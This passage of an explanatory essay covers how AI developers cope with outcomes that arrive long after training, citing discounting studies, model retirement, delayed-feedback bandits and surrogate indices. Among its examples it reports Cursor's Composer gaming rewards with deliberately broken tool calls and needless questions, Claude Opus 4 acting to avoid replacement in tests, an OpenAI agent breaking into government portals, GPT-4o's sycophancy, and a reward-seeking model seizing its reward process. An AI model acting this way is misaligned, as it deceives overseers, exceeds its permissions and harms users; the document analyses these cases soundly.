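Mazeika and colleagues infer from the hyperbolic shape of larger models' discount curves that these models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape doesn't show this, because a hyperbolic curve can be very steep. Under the formula 1/(1 + kt), with k equal to 1 per month, money 60 months away keeps only 1.6% of its value, while an exponential discounter who takes off 1% a month still values it at 55%.

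Studies disagree about whether language models discount future rewards more steeply than people do. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), which covered delays from one month to 50 years, every model did. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, using a standard questionnaire for human subjects. The models' discount rates (k) were three to eight times lower than the human figure of about 0.013 per day. At those rates, money 100 days away keeps about 43% of its value for people and 70% to 86% for the models. The two studies used different models and questions, so they don't establish that language models have become more patient.

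Many models also make choices that no discount rate can explain. Someone who discounts consistently should choose the later sum more often when it is larger and less often when the delay is longer. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' fitted choices didn't follow that pattern.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models could reason about time by adding a deadline to a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Only results within one to five years counted, so the larger sum was worthless. A model with 4 billion parameters chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mostly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models also passed, but by using a simple rule that broke down at longer horizons.

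Instructions and wording also affect the results. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how much a user should receive for waiting an hour, which measures the price of a short wait, not a discount rate. Under two versions of the prompt, Mistral Large 3's average answers ranged from about $9 to $18, depending on the continent. A third version with the same meaning raised its answer to the $25 maximum for all 193 countries. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were much more consistent.

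If these models' training episodes lasted hours at most, their choices about money years away can't come directly from training on results that far off. The models probably learned to answer such questions from text and from shorter tasks. Their choices are some evidence that preferences can extend beyond the incentivized episode, but they were hypothetical and had no consequences for the models. A model that prefers $2,000 next year to $1,000 now might still buy the cheap cooling unit when it runs a shop.

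### Learning from years of experience

Developers could also avoid the limit by continuing to train. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that agents should learn from streams of experience lasting months or years. They want rewards to come from measured results, such as a student's exam marks or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. They argue that an agent can't discover strategies that experts underrate if those experts judge its actions before seeing the effects.

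Both premises of the original argument would still hold, but training would end much later. An agent still learning in 2029 could receive an update because a supplier it chose in 2027 had failed. If the algorithm connected the failure to the choice, the incentivized episode could last for years.

Making that connection would still take a lot of data. A student who spends a year with an AI tutor produces one final exam mark. Suppose 10,000 copies of the tutor each teach a different student, and half of them, chosen at random, start with a different lesson plan. The formula from the supplier example implies that the developer could reliably detect a difference of about 0.056 standard deviations, or 0.8 marks on an exam with a standard deviation of 15. That result would be useful, but it would take a year to get, and by then the tutor may have changed too much for it to apply. An agent that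 advises one government on carbon emissions would have no comparison group.

Silver and Sutton expect new methods to help, including value functions that learn from unfinished streams and models that predict the effects of an action. These would let an agent update before the final result, just as the shopkeeper raised the year-end forecast in June. But the agent can't check a three-year forecast against the outcome until three years have passed.

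Longer streams would also put direct pressure on agents to make longer plans. Carlsmith points out that a reward-seeking model trained on month-long episodes would have an incentive to join an attempt to seize control of its reward process if the attempt would yield reward within the month. With a stream lasting years, slower attempts could be rewarded too. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents that act alone for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene, but reply that developers could gradually correct a bad reward function as users show concern or distress. This works best for harms that users notice early.

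They also see a safety benefit in having to wait for real-world results, since a new drug still needs trials however quickly an AI designs it. The wait may limit how quickly AI systems can improve themselves. It also delays the discovery that an agent's earlier advice did harm, and the agent may keep giving the same advice in the meantime.

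## Consequences that arrive after the model is retired

A model that gives bad advice may be out of service by the time the advice fails. Whether it is depends on how often the developer updates the model, how long people keep using it, and how long the result takes to appear. Updates can come within hours and models usually stay in use for a year or two, but some results take decades to appear.

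### A new version every five hours

Cursor also trains its Composer model partly on its customers' work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the training cycle, which takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The advantage of using real customers is that Cursor doesn't have to simulate them, which is much harder than simulating the computers they work on.

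Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error.

The model also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

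Most users respond to a suggested edit within an hour, so nearly all the feedback concerns the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues consider this important because training on an older version's behaviour is harder and more likely to reinforce a habit past the point where it helps. If a customer finds a bug the next morning, the model that introduced it may already be several versions old.

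### A year or two in service

Developers retire whole models much less often than Cursor updates Composer. In the table, the Claude release dates come from endoflife.date, a community-edited website, and the retirement dates come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. For the other models, the shutdown dates come from OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns, and lifetimes are counted from the date in each model's full name, which may differ slightly from its release date.

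| Model | Start | End | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | January 2027 | 30 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
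| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |

Claude models' service lives have become shorter. The six released in 2024 lasted an average of 18 months. The seven released in 2025 have a median service life of 389 days, or about 13 months. One of the seven, Haiku 4.5, has no retirement date yet, but it has already lasted longer than the median, so its retirement won't change the figure.

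A model can stay in use after its developer retires it. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for some of the Claude models they host, and OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Anyone can keep running a model whose weights are public.

A model used at a steady rate for 13 months has, on average, six and a half months of service left when it gives a piece of advice. Many consequences take longer to appear. The Heartbleed flaw reached users of the encryption software OpenSSL in March 2012, and researchers made it public 25 months later. Doctors began giving pregnant women the drug diethylstilbestrol in the 1940s, but researchers didn't link it to a rare cancer in those women's daughters until 1971. A four-year degree course takes four years to produce a graduation rate, and a mistake in a will may stay hidden until its author dies.

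### A lease signed in 2026

Suppose a developer releases a model in September 2026. In October a shopkeeper asks it to check a ten-year lease, and it replies that the rent-review clause is harmless. In October 2029 the landlord uses that clause to double the rent. If the developer retires the model 389 days after release, it does so about two years before the rent doubles.

By then, developers will have released many newer models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and four more models in the next seven weeks. endoflife.date lists seven Claude models for 2025 and 15 for 2026 so far. At those rates, a developer would release 21 to 45 models in the three years before the rent rises. A company updating its model every five hours could release more than 5,000 versions in the same period.

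The retired model won't learn from the rent rise because nobody is training it any more. The developer can still use the result in several ways:

- It can add the lease and what happened to the training data for later models.
- It can change the reward. If human raters preferred a reassuring answer because they couldn't judge the clause, the developer can have a property lawyer rate such answers.
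- It can change the written specification, the document that describes how its models should behave, so that they recommend a lawyer before anyone signs a long lease.

These changes help only if current models would make the same mistake. To find out, the developer can show them the 2026 lease and ask the shopkeeper's question again. The developer needs a record of which model answered, everything it was shown, what it advised and whether the shopkeeper followed the advice. Without the full context, a sensible answer can look careless, for example if the shopkeeper had told the model that the landlord had agreed to delete the clause.

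Once the developer knows about the mistake, it can add the lease to its standard tests and check each new model in seconds instead of waiting three years. This works because a lawyer can confirm from the text that the model misread the clause. If the model had instead recommended a supplier that later went bankrupt, the advice might still have been reasonable. The developer couldn't tell from one bankruptcy, and would need the kind of comparison that took thousands of trials in the supplier example.

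Training a 2029 model directly on the 2026 answer, as if it had written that answer itself, would work badly. Policy gradient methods can correct for a change of model by multiplying the update by the ratio of the answer's probabilities under the new and old models. If each of 500 tokens is 1% less likely under the new model, the ratio is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, so the update almost vanishes. If each token is 1% more likely, the ratio is about 145, and this one answer could outweigh the rest of the data. The late result is more useful as evidence about what to teach newer models and what to test them on.

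### Keeping the old weights

A developer that keeps the retired model's weights could give the model the same lease 100 times to see whether the bad answer was typical, then change the wording of the question to see what caused it. It could also look for other kinds of contract that the model misreads. This resembles restarting an episode from the middle, except that the developer can't rerun how the shop and the landlord responded.

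Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them to the public grow roughly in proportion to their number. Storing the weights costs little by comparison. Anthropic hopes to make past models public again, but until then outside researchers cannot use them.

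Anthropic also promises to interview each model when it is deprecated, record any preferences it has about future models, and keep a report on its deployment. It doesn't promise to act on those preferences. Its reasons include possible harm to the models and the risk that a model may behave badly to avoid being replaced, as Claude Opus 4 sometimes did in fictional test scenarios when it had no other option. The interview can't help with the lease, because it would take place in 2027, when the model's advice would still appear sound.

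The commitments don't include keeping users' conversations, and without the original conversation the developer may not be able to reproduce the mistake. Keeping everyone's conversations for a decade would create serious privacy problems. Shopkeepers could keep their own copies, but few would have a reason to until the rent went up.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI faced a real case of late discovery in 2026, when one of its agents broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates:

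- On 19 June, the agent got into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data.
- By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September, day 83, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff first saw the email the next day.
- On 15 September, the agency confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

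*OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agent's task was to find out how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. Both accounts describe an internal model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, but neither names it. OpenAI was reviewing old runs because its agents had breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, but this doesn't establish which model entered the Medicare portal.

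OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the incidents happened in June, during internal training and evaluation. If the Medicare run was part of training, any reward the agent received in June came before the security team had recorded the breach. OpenAI could still change its safeguards for later models. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the company's chief strategy officer told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that it had introduced measures to prevent a repeat.

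OpenAI could find the breach because it had kept records of what its agents did. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which cites the Guardian, the review of those records covered 50 petabytes and cost more than $500,000 a day. On 29 September, the review found another incident, which involved a New South Wales government site and had happened in June, at least 91 days earlier.

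Even with the records, it can be hard to decide what an agent did wrong. Soon after the Australian government announced the breach, Martin (2026) reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* that the portal's code directed visitors to a page that needed no login. Some security researchers therefore doubted that the agent had needed to hack anything. OpenAI gave a more serious account in an email to Services Australia, saying that the model had made the server carry out instructions. A developer would want to teach the model a different lesson in each case.

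The Medicare break-in was in OpenAI's records from June onwards, so a thorough enough search could have found it at any time. In this respect the case was easier than the lease, where the rent rise happens in 2029 and could not appear in any record from 2026.

### A result that hasn't arrived

While a developer waits, it has to decide how to count advice that hasn't failed yet. Online advertisers have the same problem over shorter periods. They want to predict which clicks will lead to a purchase, but *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) notes that the purchase can come up to a month after the person saw the advertisement. The paper adds a second model to predict the delay. An example counts as a failure if the customer has gone longer than the predicted delay without buying. If it is too early to tell, the example is left out of the training data.

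In a dataset from the advertising company Criteo, about 58.7% of purchases came on the first day, according to *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022). Suppose 10% of clicks eventually lead to a purchase. After one day the advertiser will have seen purchases from only 5.87%. For a customer who hasn't bought yet, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a later purchase:

p(1 − F) / (1 − pF) = 0.1 × 0.413 / (1 − 0.0587) ≈ 4.4%

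Here p is the share of clicks that eventually lead to a purchase, and F is the share of those purchases that have already arrived. Treating every customer who has not yet bought as a failure would make the model greatly underestimate how well advertisements work. Waiting the full 30 days would avoid that error but leave the model out of date.

With harmful advice the bias is reversed, because the failures arrive late. Suppose 10% of the leases that a model approves go wrong, spread evenly over the five years after signing. One model approves a group of leases at the start of 2027, and its successor approves another at the start of 2029. By the end of 2029, 6% of the first group and 2% of the second have gone wrong. The newer model seems three times as safe, although the two are equally bad. The developer can correct this by comparing failures within the first year of each lease, which gives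 2% for both, but this comparison misses any failure that takes longer than a year to appear.

Modelling the delay explicitly would use more of the data, but it requires knowing how long failures usually take to appear. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) points out that in advertising, the pattern of delays differs between advertisers, has a long tail and can change over time. Advertisers can at least check their estimates every month, but a developer whose models have been reviewing leases for only two years has no data on what happens in year three.

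### What waiting costs

Delay is less damaging if the same choice comes up again and again under stable conditions. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, prove this for *bandit problems*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among the same options and sees only the result of the one it picked. They measure *regret*, which is how much less the learner earns than if it had always chosen the best option. If each option's results are independent and keep the same distribution, then:

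expected regret with delay ≤ expected regret without delay + sum over options of (gap × expected maximum number of missing results)

The gap is how much worse an option is, on average, than the best one. In the supplier example the gap is 1. Suppose the assistant advises one new shop a day and each result takes 1,000 days to arrive. At most 1,000 results are missing at any time, so the delay adds at most 1,000 to the total regret, however long the assistant keeps advising shops.

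The simple algorithm behind this finding stores each supplier's results separately as they arrive and passes them to an ordinary learning algorithm. When that algorithm needs a result for a supplier and none is stored, the assistant keeps recommending that supplier until one arrives. At the start, this means recommending one supplier to every shop for 1,000 days. If that supplier is the bad one, the shops lose about 1,000 between them.

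A bounded loss can still be very large. If the assistant advised a million shops a day, a billion results would be missing at once, and the upper limit on the loss would also be a billion. A popular language model gives similar advice to a great many people before the first long-run result arrives.

The guarantee also depends on conditions that a model's long-run advice often doesn't meet. One is that the delay is unrelated to the result, but it may take three years to see that a lease was bad and ten to see that one was good. Another is that the options stay available. If the developer is choosing between two models and will retire both within 13 months, a result that takes three years can't improve the choice.

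It also assumes that the world doesn't change. Without that assumption, the regret added by delay keeps growing. Joulani and colleagues handle a changing world by running many copies of a learning algorithm, each of which waits for its own result before it chooses again. With a delay of 1,000 days, the assistant needs 1,001 copies, and each learns from only one shop in 1,001. If the algorithm's regret limit normally grows with the square root of the number of decisions, this multiplies the limit by about 32. They had no proof that delay must increase regret this much in bandit problems.

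Later research found better methods. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the best possible limit adds a term proportional to the square root of the total delay. In the supplier example, ignoring constant factors, that term is about 3,200 after 10,000 shops and 32,000 after a million, so the average per shop still falls. But these results compare the assistant with the best single supplier over the whole period, which is a poor standard if the suppliers get better or worse over time.

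### Do fast updates favour quick results?

A company that updates its model every five hours may end up with one that is good at whatever users notice within five hours. Cursor's published measures are whether an edit survives, whether the user complains and how fast the model responds. A security hole that nobody finds for two years doesn't affect any of these measures when the update is made. Over the hundreds or thousands of updates before anyone finds the hole, even a slight preference for code that looks finished could build up. Composer's broken tool calls and unnecessary questions show that this kind of training can quickly produce behaviour that scores well without helping the user.

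Similar worries came up over GPT-4o, which many users wanted OpenAI to keep. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* reports one critic's view that training on human feedback had made the model prone to flattery and to reinforcing delusions, behavior that could look like care in the short term. This criticism concerns what the training rewarded more than how often OpenAI updated the model.

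Jackson and colleagues argue that real users provide a check that simulations lack. A model that cheats on a simulated task just gets a higher score, but a customer with work to do will notice that the job isn't done, so each attempt at cheating becomes in effect a bug report. This argument is persuasive for faults that customers can see. Cursor caught both of the tricks it describes, but its account would not include any it missed.

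Updating models less often wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because a developer that releases one model a year still doesn't know what its advice will lead to in three years. Frequent updates even have an advantage, since the developer can correct the current model within hours of learning about a bad result. As with short training episodes, whether quick rewards predict good results later matters more. Clear, well-tested code probably pleases a customer today and causes fewer failures in two years, but a confident answer about a lease may please the shopkeeper just as much when it is wrong.

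Cursor expects to receive user feedback less often as its agents take on longer tasks and users check in only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues think the feedback will also be clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. Clearer feedback would help with mistakes that appear by the end of the task. For a fault that takes two years to surface, Cursor would still need something it can measure now that predicts the fault.

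## Predicting long-run outcomes from early measurements

Medical researchers have long used early measurements in place of outcomes that take years to observe. A cancer trial, for example, may measure tumour size after a few months instead of waiting to measure survival. Such a measurement is called a *surrogate*. Online platforms similarly test a change for a week or two and try to predict its effect over a year. These tests are the closest evidence available to an AI developer because they involve software and randomly chosen users, and platforms occasionally wait long enough to check the prediction.

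### Prentice's condition

An early measurement can correlate with the late outcome without being a valid surrogate for it. For example, vending machines with many repeat customers in their first month may earn more over the year because they are in busy places. If so, an AI model that attracts repeat customers some other way won't necessarily earn more.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter condition in 1989. Once the surrogate is known, knowing the treatment must not improve the prediction of the late outcome:

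P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Here W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the late outcome. Suppose two patients have tumours of the same size, but only one took the drug. Under Prentice's condition, both have the same chance of surviving five years. A drug that shrinks tumours but damages the heart violates the condition, because the damage affects survival but not tumour size.

### The surrogate index

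Several early measurements together can capture effects that a single one would miss. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of online advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted purchases. A clickbait advertisement also attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product, so a forecast of purchases based on clicks alone will be too high. Also recording how long visitors stay on the seller's website would reduce the error.

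Their method needs two datasets. One comes from the experiment, which records the treatment and the early measurements S but is too recent to include the late outcome Y. The other is older and contains S and Y, though not the treatment. Both can include background information X from before the treatment, such as a person's age. The *surrogate index* is the average late outcome in the older data among cases with the same S and X:

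index(S, X) = average of Y, given S and X

In a randomised experiment, the estimated long-run effect is:

effect = average index in the treated group − average index in the untreated group

The estimate is correct under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: among people with the same X, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. Random assignment ensures this.
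- *Surrogacy*: Prentice's condition holds in the experiment, given X.
- *Comparability*: people with the same S and X have the same distribution of late outcomes in both datasets.

Suppose a developer tests a new version of the vending model on some machines for a month. In records from older machines, a regression links each repeat customer in the first month to $8 more profit over the year, and each late delivery to $50 less. The new version averages 30 more repeat customers per machine than the old one, but 2 more late deliveries. The forecast effect on yearly profit is 30 × $8 − 2 × $50 = $140 per machine.

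The index can also be less noisy than the outcome it predicts, because it leaves out chance events that happen after the early measurements, as the first step's profit did in the supplier example. But the smaller margin of error depends on the assumptions of surrogacy and comparability, which the developer can't test with these two datasets because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

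### Nine years of job training

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, the programme offered its services to 4,405 randomly chosen people and withheld them from 1,040 others. Over nine years it raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Without using that result, the researchers built an index from the early employment, earnings and welfare payments of 13,725 people at three other sites. The table compares the index's forecasts for Riverside, in percentage points, with those from the simpler method of assuming that the early effect on employment will last.

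| Quarters observed | Early effect | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index almost exactly matched the true effect, while the early effect was nearly twice as large because the programme's benefits faded. With only one quarter of data, the index was much too low.

The full records also made it possible to test the assumptions. With six quarters of measurements, knowing who had been offered the programme added almost nothing to the prediction, as surrogacy requires. Comparability did not hold, because people in Riverside worked slightly less in the long run than similar people elsewhere with the same early record. The forecast was still accurate, probably because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when the untreated group's average is subtracted from the treated group's.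 A gap that depended on people's early results would not cancel out. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data would have been consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

### Two weeks and two months at Netflix

In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied the method to 200 tests of Netflix's recommendation algorithms, which compared 1,098 new variants with existing versions. They used the first 14 days of a measure to predict its average over 63 days. The prediction led to the same statistical conclusion (better, worse or no clear difference) as the full 63 days of data in about 95% of cases.

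That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting "no clear difference" would have been right about 79% of the time. The decisions to launch a change are more informative. Of the variants that would have been launched based on the index, 79% showed a clear benefit at two months. They included 65% of all the variants with a clear benefit at two months and none that turned out to be clearly harmful.

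Missing a third of the good changes may be acceptable if it is easy to run more tests. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more tests to get the same total benefit from two-week tests as from two-month tests, and switching could make room for up to four times as many. However, the 63-day average included the first 14 days, which made it easier to predict. A two-month result is also weak evidence about effects that take years.

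### Discounts at the Boston Globe

In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used a surrogate index to decide which Boston Globe digital subscribers should get a discount. In their first experiment, 806 of about 45,000 subscribers paid $4.99 a week instead of $6.93 for eight weeks. The discount cost the newspaper up to $15.52 per subscriber during those weeks, while any benefit would come later, from people who would otherwise have cancelled.

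The researchers compared several ways of choosing which subscribers should get discounts, judging each by revenue over 18 months. Choosing those whose revenue the discounts raised most in the first one to six months was not detectably better than giving no discounts. Choosing them with an index built from six months of revenue and reading habits was better than giving no discounts. This method earned $8 less per subscriber than a rule based on the actual 18-month results, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more.

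Early revenue was still a useful predictor. An index built from revenue alone did not perform detectably worse than one that also included reading habits, though the estimates were imprecise. Treating early revenue as the goal was a mistake because it was mainly useful for predicting who would stay.

Yang and colleagues also show that targeting requires a less accurate index than forecasting does. If the index correctly predicts whether a discount helps each kind of subscriber, the newspaper will make the right choices even if the predicted amounts are wrong.

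### Early gains that become losses

An effect that changes sign over time is much more dangerous than one that grows or fades. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought such reversals were rare. They also found that it was often hard to find a better surrogate than the early value of the measure they cared about, and many preferred that value to a complicated index that nobody could explain.

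This claim is based on the judgement of experienced people rather than a count. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence, partly because long experiments are expensive. Companies also tend to end a test early if the effect is very large, so the long tests that exist are not a typical sample.

The participants named three areas where reversals are more common: the quality of content, aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games, and some pricing experiments. In an example of the first, Facebook showed a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer of its usual quality terms, including those against clickbait. After one month these users were more active by most measures, and the number of items they viewed had risen by about 0.4%, so a one-month test would have favoured removing the quality terms. After two years they were less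 active than other users.

YouTube saw the opposite pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's. In both cases, low-quality material held people's attention at first and seems to have made the service less attractive later.

A short test can badly underestimate an effect even when the effect doesn't later reverse. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the music service Pandora assigned almost 35 million listeners to one of nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Listeners' long-run response was three times what a month-long test would have shown, according to an abstract from the Toulouse School of Economics (2019). In another Pandora experiment, described in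 *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, the effect on listening took more than a year to settle.

### The surrogate paradox

In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a surrogate but worsens the long-run outcome, even though the surrogate normally predicts a better outcome and the treatment affects that outcome only through the surrogate. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) explains the paradox using a streaming service. People with plenty of free time watch more and are also less likely to cancel, so past data will exaggerate how much extra viewing prevents cancellations.

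In the worst case, the forecast has the wrong sign. Suppose 80% of subscribers are loyal and will stay whatever happens, while 20% are thinking of leaving. A new feature makes the loyal ones watch two more hours a week and the others one hour less, which causes 5% of the others to cancel. Average viewing rises by 1.4 hours, so the index predicts a gain, but the service loses 1% of its subscribers. If the company knew which subscribers were loyal, it could include that in X and forecast the loss.

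Detailed records often don't solve this problem. Pandora's experiment had measured the true effects, so researchers could compare them with estimates from observational data alone. Sigerson and colleagues report that a wide range of methods often gave biased estimates of the long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign.

A company that has run many experiments can instead use them to learn how early measurements relate to long-run outcomes. Bibaut and colleagues compare changes in viewing with changes in cancellations across past experiments. Because people are randomly assigned, each group has about the same amount of free time on average, so free time no longer explains why more viewing goes with fewer cancellations.

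Chance differences between the groups remain, however. If one group happens to contain more people with free time, both its viewing and its retention will look better. When the real effects are tiny, these accidents can make viewing and retention appear related, and adding more experiments of the same size doesn't fix this. Splitting each group at random, then measuring viewing in one half and retention in the other, prevents the same accident from affecting both. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) extends this method to relationships of almost any shape. The method still assumes, roughly, that an extra hour of viewing has the same effect whoever watches it. That isn't true of the loyal and wavering subscribers, so its predictions could still be wrong for them.

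*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) offers a method for cases where no past experiments exist. It requires two indirect measures of the hidden factor. In a study of job training, the hidden factor might be ability, measured by a test score from before the training and a survey of job-seeking skills afterwards. The test score measures ability imperfectly, so adjusting for it alone would leave some confounding. The survey helps correct for this, provided it is related to later earnings only through ability, background and the early results. In data from Job Corps, an American training programme, the method closely matched experimental results where the ordinary index was biased. It still assumes that the treatment affects long-run outcomes only through the early measurements.

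### Updating on partial results

Some late outcomes arrive gradually, so a learner can start using them before they are complete. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to podcast recommendations at Spotify. The aim is to find new shows that people keep listening to, measured by the number of days they return to a show in the 59 days after first hearing it.

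Their algorithm learns from older shows how early listening relates to the final total. A simplified version shows how it updates a forecast. Suppose new listeners return on an average of 1 day in the first week and 3.5 days in total, and that for a new show with M listeners so far:

expected total = 3.5 + slope × (average days in first week − 1)

slope = 0.2 / (0.04 + 2/M)

The 0.2 is the covariance between shows' first-week averages and their totals, 0.04 is the variance of the first-week averages across shows, and 2 is the variance among listeners to the same show. If the first 50 listeners return on an average of 1.4 days, the slope is 2.5 and the expected total rises to 4.5. With 5,000 listeners, the same average would raise it to about 5.5, because an average over that many listeners is less likely to be high by luck.

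The real algorithm updates its forecast every day, using all the days observed so far. To recommend a show, it draws a random value from the range of plausible totals for each show and picks the one with the highest draw. It therefore still recommends shows with uncertain prospects to some listeners but soon stops recommending clearly poor ones.

McDonald and colleagues tested the new algorithm on past listening data for 200 shows, simulating 180 days of recommendations. An algorithm that waited for complete results had no data to learn from for the first 60 days and did poorly. Another, which used only whether people returned the next day, was competitive for about a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on the wrong shows. Of the three, the new algorithm performed closest to one that received all 60 days of results immediately. In the data, eight days of listening explained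 half of the variation between shows, and a month explained 95%.

This could suit a vending business, where sales happen every day. It would help less with the ten-year lease, which produces no partial results before the landlord uses the clause.

### Training a model against a surrogate

AI developers can use a surrogate to choose between finished models or as a reward in training, and the second is much riskier. Suppose that, across 100 versions of a model, a surrogate has a correlation of 0.7 with the late outcome and both are normally distributed. The version with the best surrogate score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on the surrogate and about 1.8 above average on the late outcome. So even an imperfect surrogate is very useful for choosing between models, as long as the relationship holds.

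Training can break that relationship. If the developer rewards the vending model each month based on its surrogate index, the model might learn to offer a free drink to anyone who comes back. A hundred extra repeat customers would raise the forecast by $800, but these customers come for the free drinks and may leave when the offer ends. Surrogacy fails because the drinks cost money that the index leaves out, and comparability fails because repeat customers in the older data paid for their drinks. The developer can add the cost of free drinks to the index, but with further training the model may learn another way to raise the forecast without improving the long-run outcome.

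One workshop participant described a similar risk for platforms. Past tests might show that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team could then raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, which would do little for day-60 activity. Sigerson and colleagues add that an index learned from one kind of change can mislead when applied to another, and that simple surrogates may do badly for radical changes to a product. A newly trained model may be a bigger change than a new ranking formula, so a surrogate's success on ordinary product tests is only limited evidence that it will work for a new model.

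OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how a useful early signal can contribute to a bad result. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

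OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI believed that the update's changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company released the update because a trial with a small number of users had gone well, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

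This is weaker evidence about surrogates than it first appears. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how it used memory and newer data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The problem also became clear within days of the release rather than years. OpenAI's release checks did not test for flattery, and its trial used measures that favoured the same agreeable answers as the new reward. A measurement left out of training would have been a better check than the trial, and the closest OpenAI had to one was its testers' doubts.

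Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking surrogates. An AI developer could keep a random group of users on an older model for a year and compare their outcomes with everyone else's, but a three-year comparison would mean running the model long after it would normally be retired.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That could help detect advice that people regret after a few months, but not the bad advice about the lease, because its problems take three years to show.

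## Judging actions by forecast, simulated or past outcomes

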